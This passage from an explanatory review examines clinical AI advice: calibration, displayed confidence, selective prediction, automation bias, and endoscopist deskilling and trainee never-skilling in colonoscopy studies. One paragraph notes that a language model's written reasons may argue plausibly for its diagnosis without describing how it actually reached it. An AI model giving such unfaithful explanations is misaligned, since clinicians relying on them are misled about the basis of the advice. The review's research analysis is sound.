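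The other 35 errors are labeled 95%. They occur even with perfect calibration, and the high score makes them harder to catch because it gives the radiologist less reason to check. If the hospital changes its X-ray machines and the program becomes right on only 80% of the first group, 140 errors will carry the 95% label. Double-checking the doubtful group would then catch at most 105 of 245 errors, or 43%.

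Calibration alone is also not enough to help clinicians spot wrong answers. A program that showed 86% confidence on every one of the 1,000 X-rays would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 860 of them, but its score would be the same for right and wrong answers.

The most dangerous errors may also have high confidence scores, because the score usually comes from the same calculation as the answer. If a model has learned to associate old age with pneumonia, that association will give an 82-year-old without pneumonia both a wrong answer and a high score. Tschandl's altered probabilities, which gave the highest figure to a wrong diagnosis, show that such scores can mislead.

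### How clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty

Clinicians often respond weakly to confidence scores. When Chanda's program displayed its certainty, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-certainty answers and 6.96 for low-certainty answers. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the program was certain (7.82 against 7.69).

The experiment with boxes and example images also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94% with each diagnosis. The researchers chose the level at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right, but it still influenced physicians. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the non-radiologists and that radiologists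 were sceptical of example images shown with low confidence.

In the radiography experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants' trust in the program fell during the study, which was reasonable because the program was often wrong. The experiment did not vary the displayed confidence percentage separately, so the percentage's effect is unknown.

Leroy and colleagues cite research in which explicit signs of uncertainty brought people's trust in AI closer to the level it deserved. In the second Pakistani trial of ChatGPT advice, physicians scored higher when they saw ratings of its likely accuracy. That trial is the strongest evidence that showing such ratings can reduce harm from wrong advice, although the benefit depends on the ratings being low where the advice is wrong.

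### Hiding the answers that are probably wrong

A program can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low and leave the decision to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports that, in a study of chest X-rays for a severe form of lung injury, physicians were more accurate than the model on the X-rays where the model had low confidence, and the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. Letting the model read first and passing its uncertain cases to physicians gave better results than using the model or physicians alone.

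That calculation assumed that physicians who receive a case from the AI decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, again using patients in respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

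| Decisions on conditions the AI got wrong or withheld | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they left out needed treatments as often as if they had seen the wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that either clinicians took the message shown in place of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or the conditions with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Readers of mammograms seem to make a similar mistake when they take a missing mark as reassurance. Every participant in the group had confirmed beforehand that the message did not express an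 opinion, so a short instruction is evidently not enough to prevent the mistake.

Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed less affected. With AI, they left out needed treatments 2 percentage points more often than without it, compared with 13 points for the others. Experience may have taught them what the message meant, but they also tended to be older and were more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

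The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with the later ones. The experiment also favored selective prediction, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction. A real program would have to use its own confidence scores to decide what to withhold, and would still show wrong predictions that had high scores.

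*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that a language model with high diagnostic accuracy does not necessarily abstain when it should. The paper argues for testing separately whether a model asks for missing information and whether it hands the case to a clinician, because a test that only lets the model answer or abstain can hide the difference.

### Written reasons from language models

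A written reason may be easier to check than a heat map. If a model writes that a patient probably has a clot in the lung because she recently had surgery and her leg is swollen, a physician can confirm both facts from the record, but not that the model used them. The model generates its reasons as text, as it does the diagnosis, so they may make a plausible case for the answer without describing how the model reached it. Checking the stated facts also does not reveal facts that the model left out, such as a rash that points to another disease.

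There is little direct evidence on how such reasons affect clinicians. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis with and without the reasons. Neither the Columbia experiment, in which wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, nor *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that fluent reasons help people catch errors.

### When an explanation can help

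These results suggest that an explanation can help a clinician reject wrong advice only if checking it is easier than solving the case afresh, and if the check gives a different result when the advice is wrong than when it is right. Verification complexity would therefore matter for explanations as well as for advice. No trial has tested this inference directly.

A box around a suspected rib fracture meets the first requirement, because looking at one rib takes less time than searching the whole X-ray. It also meets the second if the rib inside a false box is plainly intact. The biased model's heat maps met neither requirement for most clinicians. They were hard to interpret, and even a correct interpretation did not show whether the patient had pneumonia.

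Explanations made of clinical features fall in between. Chanda's program named features that dermatologists know, but two clinicians explaining the same image often chose different ones. Their average overlap was 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical lists), about the same as the overlap between clinicians and the program. If dermatologists disagree that much about which features matter, a doubtful feature on the program's list is weak evidence that its diagnosis is wrong.

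Explanations may also help clinicians find some kinds of mistakes but not others. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used a program that judged how far a cancer had spread. Explanations that let them verify individual tumours helped them find errors in the program's assessment of those tumours, but not errors in how it combined its findings into a stage. They most trusted a different explanation, which followed clinicians' own reasoning about staging, but it took more mental effort to use.

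Explanations help little when a program wrongly reports that an image is normal. A heat map can show which parts of the image contributed to that result, but a clinician still has to search the whole image to find a cancer the program missed.

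## Whether endoscopists lose skill after routine AI use

The most direct evidence of how clinicians perform once AI is switched off comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found that the unaided performance of Polish endoscopists declined after their clinics introduced polyp-detection software. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Studies in Norway and Japan have not found the same decline.

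### What the software does during a colonoscopy

An endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall on a screen while slowly pulling the tube back. Meanwhile, CADe software draws boxes around suspected polyps, and some systems also make a sound. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 26 to 27 false alerts per colonoscopy. Most are brief and come from artefacts on the bowel wall or leftover bowel contents.

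Finding adenomas takes two skills, bringing the whole bowel wall into view and noticing polyps once they are on the screen. The software helps only with noticing, because it can mark only what the camera shows.

Patients of endoscopists with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to die of a colorectal cancer that appears after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because the ADR reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. If so, raising the ADR by finding tiny adenomas only because AI software marks them may protect patients less than raising it by the same amount through a more careful search.

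Randomised trials usually find a higher adenoma detection rate (ADR) when endoscopists use AI software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. But the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software, because there is little evidence about its effect on cancers and deaths.

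### How the software could weaken unaided detection

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, ask whether AI assistance could speed up skill loss without users noticing. They call the paper a theoretical perspective, and it gives a reason to look for deskilling but no evidence that it happens. They also note that little research exists on how AI assistants affect users' cognitive skills.

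Budzyń and colleagues propose that endoscopists who get used to the software may come to over-rely on it, then be less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

Some of the evidence comes from eye tracking. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 video sequences to 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy, once with polyp-detection software and once without. With the software, participants' eyes travelled a shorter distance and they mistook normal bowel wall for polyps more often. The software spotted polyps faster than people did but did not make people react faster.

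A shorter eye path does not necessarily mean a worse search, since radiologists who looked at less of the breast with AI were still more accurate. The experiment also measured people while the software was running, so it cannot show whether they keep searching less when it is off. Troya and colleagues mention deskilling only as a possible consequence.

Where endoscopists look seems to affect what they find. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a trial of a system that tracked endoscopists' gaze with a screen-mounted eye tracker and guided it towards the edges of the picture. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% in the control group, and the procedures took about as long. If guiding the gaze outwards helps endoscopists find more adenomas, those who get used to waiting for the AI's boxes could plausibly find fewer.

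However, endoscopists differ in how they use the boxes. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, none of whom relied on the software alone. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, and those in mid-career mostly used the software as a safety net. Most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. The sample is small, but it suggests that the most experienced endoscopists may be the least likely to let the software do the searching for them.

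In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the software to notice polyps might put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills she needs when the software is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside it, are more concerned because current systems do not warn an endoscopist who withdraws too quickly or leaves part of the wall unseen.

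### The Polish study

Between late November and mid-December 2021, the Polish clinics installed Olympus software for a randomised trial of AI in colonoscopy. From then on, the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so endoscopists could not choose when to use it.

Budzyń and colleagues used records from the four clinics to compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation to let endoscopists get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

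| | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which endoscopists found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after they began using AI routinely. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89).

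The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 28.4% before the clinics had any AI and 25.3% with AI, but some press accounts gave 28.4% as the rate with AI. This mistake turns a comparison over time into a comparison of doctors with and without software. It also hides the fact that endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the software than before it arrived. *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, says the study shows that AI can boost the ADR when it is on. That is true only in comparison with the days without AI in the same period, and a 3-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

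### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The biggest known change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave clinics room for more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the period before the software arrived and 1,382 in the period after, including those with AI. Patients from further down a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas, although no one checked this.

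The later group of patients included more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised the ADR, but it was also younger (median age 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. These recorded differences seem to have cancelled out, because the odds ratio was almost the same before adjustment (0.70) as after it (0.69).

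If a change in the patients explains the decline, it must therefore be one that the clinics did not record or the analysis did not use. The most likely candidate is the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 35.1% of patients before the software arrived and 39.8% after. The adjusted model also grouped patients returning for a check with those whose reason was unknown. In the Norwegian trial, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56.4% of patients who came for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in 29.7% of those who came with symptoms. A modest shift in why the patients with unknown reasons came could account for some of the Polish decline.

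Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the unaided patients in the later period were randomly assigned to that group. She also notes that the endoscopists' overall unaided ADR, 25.7%, was well below the 35% that American endoscopists now aim for, so the result may not apply to them. The records did not include withdrawal times, which could have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying.

The size of the fall varied widely between clinics. The later rates for Centres 2 and 4 in this table follow from the published totals.

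| | ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, in which a rate that was high partly by luck drops the next time. But regression to the mean should also raise the rates of clinics that had bad luck, and none of the four improved. It can better explain why Centre 3 fell furthest than why the overall rate fell. Still, the overall result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

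UCSF CODEX concludes that the best-performing endoscopists declined the most. The evidence is weak because it comes from comparing clinics, and most endoscopists did too few colonoscopies for anyone to measure their individual change reliably.

Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before the software arrived and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. UCSF CODEX considers this reassuring, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

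Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found also stayed about the same (1.91 and 1.92). If endoscopists had searched less carefully, they should have missed some adenomas in these patients too, and the average should have dropped a little. The stable average fits better with a second group in which fewer patients had adenomas, but this evidence is weak because the averages are imprecise.

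The detection rate on days with AI gives a stronger reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and endoscopists had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, not 25.3%. Inattention on the unaided days cannot explain the low rate on AI days. Either experienced endoscopists using AI had become worse than they used to be without it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second seems more likely to explain at least part of the fall, though chance may also have contributed.

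### Whether unaided comparison groups make AI look better

Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reason why the expected 34% could be too high. In many randomised trials, the same endoscopists work with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, the unaided group's results will be worse as a result, and the software will seem more useful than it is.

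A large American study avoids this problem because endoscopists in its control group did not have the software and so could not have lost skill by using it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 points in the software's favour. Deskilled comparison groups therefore cannot account for the whole benefit seen in trials. They could account for some of it, since the pooled trials found a larger gain of 8 points, but the American gain may also have been smaller because endoscopists could choose not to use the software.

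The study cannot show how well endoscopists performed without the software after they had used it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the data did not include which colonoscopies used the software. Of 124 endoscopists surveyed, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. If they got worse at the remaining colonoscopies, the loss was too small to cancel the gain in adenoma detection. Dominitz and colleagues conclude that the effect on skill "remains undetermined". Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an accompanying editorial raised the possibility that the software hides a lack of skill until the software is removed.

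### Norwegian endoscopists after the software was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three consecutive phases, before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

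The measure was PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Norway's national registry uses it instead of the ADR because PDR-5 does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

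The experienced endoscopists' rate barely changed. The inexperienced endoscopists did better with the software, even after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). After removal of the software, their rate looks higher than at the start, but the odds ratio was only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

The difference arises partly because three inexperienced endoscopists with low rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they counted for less in the average. The rate for the other four barely changed, from 37.5% before the software to 38.8% after its removal.

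For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large lasting loss of skill, but weak evidence against a modest one.

It could also have missed a loss of skill that affected only small polyps, because PDR-5 excludes polyps under 5 mm. The software mostly helps endoscopists find small adenomas, so relying on it would be most likely to weaken their ability to find these. In Poland, the ADR fell but the number of advanced adenomas did not, so the missing adenomas may have been mostly small.

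The experienced endoscopists also gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were unenthusiastic and did not use it effectively, which fits the interviews with late-career endoscopists in Canada. People who never relied on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so these endoscopists' stable rate may be weak evidence about those who do rely on it.

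Among the inexperienced endoscopists, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Their unaided colonoscopies before and after using the software were about 17 months apart on average, long enough to have improved without it. All endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, so the trial cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the software.

### Three years of mixed use in Japan

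*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had the detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group's results with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows whether performance is rising or falling over successive colonoscopies.

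In rooms without the AI software, endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before the software arrived improved over the three years. Those who started below 25% did not change significantly.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That seems too strong. The study covered a single centre and excluded patients examined by novices, and some of its researchers had developed the software, as the editorial notes. Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years. The study also had no comparison group working entirely without the software. The result rules out a decline large enough to outweigh any such improvement, but the software may still have slowed their learning.

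The editorial also contrasts the result with the Polish study, which it describes as finding a decline, mainly among less experienced endoscopists, after clinics withdrew the software. In fact, the Polish clinics were still using the software on other days, and all 19 endoscopists were experienced.

Henry and East found a different problem in the Japanese data, where endoscopists had found more serious disease without the software than with it. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look close to cancerous, made up 4.6% without it and 3.0% with it. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% without it and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the software's boxes may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

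Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. There were 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, compared with 72 and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so endoscopists should not have needed software to see them. They think differences between the patients that the matching did not capture are a more likely explanation.

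The percentages also seem to exaggerate the difference. Among 2,356 patients, 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4%, not 4.6%. The published figures make sense if they are shares of all the growths found, about 1,700 without the software and 2,400 with it. In that case, software that finds many extra small polyps will lower the percentage of serious ones even if endoscopists miss none. High-grade adenomas per patient were almost equally common in the two groups. The gap in cancers remains, and chance would produce one that large only about one time in 25. But an unnoticed difference between the patients is a more plausible explanation than a box on the screen leading an experienced endoscopist to overlook a 2 cm tumour.

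This dispute is about how well endoscopists perform with the software, not how well they perform once it is off. It matters for deskilling mainly because it shows that matching left some differences between the two groups of patients, and a study that compares ADRs over time depends on patients being similar from one period to the next.

### A lapse of attention or a lost skill

Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided colonoscopies during a period when the same endoscopists used AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided colonoscopies after the software had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the different results, because the software's effect should be strongest while endoscopists are still using it and may fade after they stop.

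The Polish endoscopists may have had a temporary lapse of attention. An endoscopist who is used to AI drawing boxes around possible polyps may search less actively on a day without them, although she could still find the adenomas if she looked as hard as she once did. If she had lost skill, she would look just as hard and still miss a flat adenoma that she would have noticed a year earlier, and she would need practice to recover that ability.

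The short time scale suggests a lapse rather than a true loss of skill. Endoscopists with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to lose a well-practised skill within about three months, especially while still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues argue that factors unrelated to AI would not change experienced endoscopists' skills much over such a short period, but the same reasoning also counts against a true loss of skill caused by AI.

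However, the timing does not explain everything, because the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between colonoscopies with and without the software and did not get worse. They may have stayed attentive for some other reason, or changes in the patients may have caused much of the Polish decline. No one has measured the same endoscopists both on unaided days during the period of AI use and after its removal, so the claim that the effect fades relies on comparing different doctors in different countries with different measures. Pedersen's results also average the whole phase after removal, which could hide a lapse of a few weeks.

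An adenoma missed during an unaided colonoscopy stays in the patient's bowel whether the endoscopist was inattentive or had lost a skill, but the cause affects what the clinic should do. A reminder at the start of an unaided session might be enough to prevent a lapse in attention, whereas a lost skill would call for regular practice without the software.

### What a crossover trial would show

Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it, and called for randomised crossover trials. In such a trial, researchers would first measure every endoscopist's unaided ADR. They would then randomly assign half of the endoscopists to use AI for several months while the other half worked without it, and later swap the groups. Both groups would do some unaided colonoscopies throughout, on randomly chosen patients.

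During the first months, a national event such as the suspension of screening would affect both groups alike. If only the group using AI found fewer adenomas on its unaided days, the software would be the likely cause. Researchers could then follow that group after the software was removed. A detection rate that recovered within days or weeks would suggest a lapse, while one that stayed low for months would suggest a lost skill. Eye tracking and withdrawal times would help show whether endoscopists were searching less or searching as hard but noticing less.

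Crossover trials usually assume that the effect of one condition disappears before the next begins. Skill loss would violate that assumption, because endoscopists who used AI first would still perform worse after they stopped using it. The most reliable comparison would therefore come from the months before the groups swapped. Data from after the swap would show whether the loss lasted.

The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400 in each. Both figures are minimums, because colonoscopies by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number by different endoscopists.

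Researchers could get a quicker answer by having endoscopists watch the same recorded colonoscopies before and after months of AI use, since the polyps in a recording do not change. But this would test only whether endoscopists notice what is on the screen, not whether they have become less careful about moving the camera to see behind each fold.

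## Whether trainees who learn with AI acquire the skill at all

The endoscopists in the Polish study were already highly experienced when the software was introduced, so researchers could compare their unaided results before and after. A trainee who uses the software from her first colonoscopy has no earlier unaided results to compare. If she cannot find adenomas without it, her record will show no decline, and she will have no earlier skill to recover with practice.

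Trainees also improve with experience, which can hide a shortfall in learning. Suppose a trainee's unaided ADR rises from 20% to 32% during two years with the software, but would have risen to 38% without it. Her record would show the 12-point gain, but the 6-point shortfall would appear only in a comparison with similar trainees who learned without the software. Pedersen's trial had no such group, so it cannot show whether its inexperienced endoscopists learned less than they otherwise would have.

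Trainees who fall short during training may also fail to catch up later. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which trainees' detection rates predicted their rates after training and improved little once training ended.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

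Abdulnour and colleagues link all three risks to cognitive off-loading, in which learners hand mental work to a tool. Handing over rote tasks can free attention for harder ones. The risks arise when learners hand over the harder tasks, such as working out a diagnosis.

Each risk should show up differently when clinicians are tested without AI. A deskilled clinician does worse than she used to. A never-skilled clinician does worse than peers who trained without AI, though she may be doing better than she ever has. A mis-skilled clinician makes the AI's mistakes. For example, a trainee who learned from a program that often mistook a harmless shadow for pneumonia might keep making that mistake without the program. Researchers can't distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling by total scores alone, so they would also have to compare the errors.

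Cottingham (2026) describes a perspective article in which Nan Liu and his team propose how never-skilling arises. Students may never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers. They may also fail to learn when to trust or verify an output, or lose the ability to monitor their own reasoning and recognise uncertainty. According to a blog post by the education company OnlineMedEd, the article warns of "false proficiency", competence that seems real only while the AI is available.

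These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls the proposal "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon".

The evidence on mis-skilling covers only its first step, accepting an error. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer diagnostic questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it. The students had the explanations while they answered, so the trial shows that beginners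 follow plausible errors, but not that they remember those errors and repeat them later.

### Supervising the learner and the AI together

To counter these risks, Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a supervision method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation). UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* describes it as a way to supervise both the learner's thinking and her use of AI. Ochsner's teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, compare it to the One-Minute Preceptor, an established method of brief bedside teaching, and give the questions for each step.

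Suppose a resident has asked a language model about a patient with chest pain and reports that the likely cause is a blood clot in the lung. Her supervisor would go through these steps:

- **Diagnosis:** He asks what she thought herself and what she typed into the model.
- **Evidence:** He asks which findings support a clot and which count against it, and whether she read the sources that the model cited.
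- **Feedback:** He asks where her reasoning differed from the model's, and which was right.
- **Teaching:** He explains what the case shows about clinical reasoning and about using AI.
- **AI recommendation:** He advises her on how to use the AI safely from then on.

The method is weaker if the resident has already read the model's answer, because she may sincerely give its reasoning as her own. A handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) tells supervisors to have the learner think aloud. This reveals more if she does it before consulting the AI. Altal and colleagues suggest a similar order for colonoscopy, in which the trainee judges the type of polyp before the software shows its prediction.

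DEFT-AI also requires a supervisor who can tell whether the resident or the model reasoned better. Most of today's supervisors learned without AI, but future supervisors may not have. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed the method in a review article, not a trial, so its effect on residents' unaided skill has yet to be tested.

### What AI does for trainees while it is on

Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of polyp-detection software, four in trainees and one in endoscopists who practised independently but had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. Endoscopists found adenomas in 46.2% of patients with the software and 38.2% without it. After weighting the trials, the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 17% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 7% to 29%), or one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 colonoscopies.

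| Trial | Endoscopists | ADR without the software | ADR with the software ÷ ADR without it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 8 novices | 16.2% | 1.28 (0.87 to 1.89) |
| Japan, 2024 | 6 trainees with 0 to 20 colonoscopies | 61.0% | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.18) |
| Hong Kong, 2024 (ENDOAID-TRAIN) | 22 trainees with under 500 | 44.5% | 1.29 (1.12 to 1.49) |
| United States, 2026 | 16 trainees, most with under 500 | 34.9% | 1.16 (0.99 to 1.36) |
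| Italy and Switzerland, 2022 | 10 independent endoscopists with under 2,000 | 44.5% | 1.20 (1.02 to 1.40) |

The strongest evidence comes from ENDOAID-TRAIN, in which Lau and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients. It was the only one of the five that Altal and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. Its ratio of 1.29 implies an ADR of about 57% with the software. Trainees also removed harmless growths more often with the software (52.1% against 35.0%), so it helped them notice more growths but not judge which were worth removing.

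Altal and colleagues found no difference in advanced adenomas, which endoscopists detected in 9.0% of patients with the software and 9.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss. The benefit also did not rise or fall steadily with experience, though five trials with different software and patients could easily miss such a pattern.

A trial in Taiwan found a similar result for doctors early in their careers. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies had an adenoma detection rate of 58.0% with the software and 47.9% without it. More experienced endoscopists gained less, and their gain could be due to chance.

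### Why a better result with AI is not evidence of learning

A trainee's result with the software combines her skill with the software's. Suppose the software marks 80% of the adenomas that appear on the screen, and trainees accept every correct mark. A trainee who notices half of the unmarked adenomas finds 90% in all, and one who notices 70% of them finds 94%. The 20-point gap in unaided skill shrinks to 4 points with the software on, so a supervisor who looked only at assisted results could easily miss it.

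*Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* (2024) measured learning and assistance separately. The 26 readers classified lumps in the thyroid gland, studied 3,000 cases and then took a second test. Their accuracy without AI rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, and with AI it reached 75.8%. Of the 7.8-point gain, 3.2 points remained without AI and 4.6 depended on it. If the researchers had compared only the first unaided score with the final AI-assisted score, they might have credited the whole gain to the training.

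*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) has this problem, though its title suggests that it measured skill. Eight radiology residents at an Italian hospital scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its scores already on the screen. They requested the AI on 70% of the X-rays where it was optional. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed more closely with one another (0.81 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

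Savardi and colleagues call this improvement upskilling. But they did not test the residents without AI afterward, so the improvement may have disappeared as soon as the AI was off. They also report that residents resisted the AI's mistakes, but this was true only of large ones. When the AI's score was off by between 2 and 3 points out of 18, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Above 3 points, the residents' errors stopped growing. If residents learn an AI's errors, they will probably learn the moderate ones, because those do not look absurd.

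### Tests with the AI switched off

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) did include a later test without AI. Students first judged from X-rays how deep the decay between teeth had spread. Four weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned them to an hour's teaching with or without AI. The AI group saw each training X-ray both plain and with the program's coloured marks. The next day, 79 students took a new test without AI.

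| | AI-assisted teaching (41 students) | Conventional teaching (38 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 60, before and after | 30.0 and 27.7 | 28.8 and 27.4 |
| Average error in depth category, before and after | 0.81 and 0.90 | 0.84 and 0.96 |
| Minutes taken, before and after | 17.2 and 12.8 | 19.8 and 15.8 |

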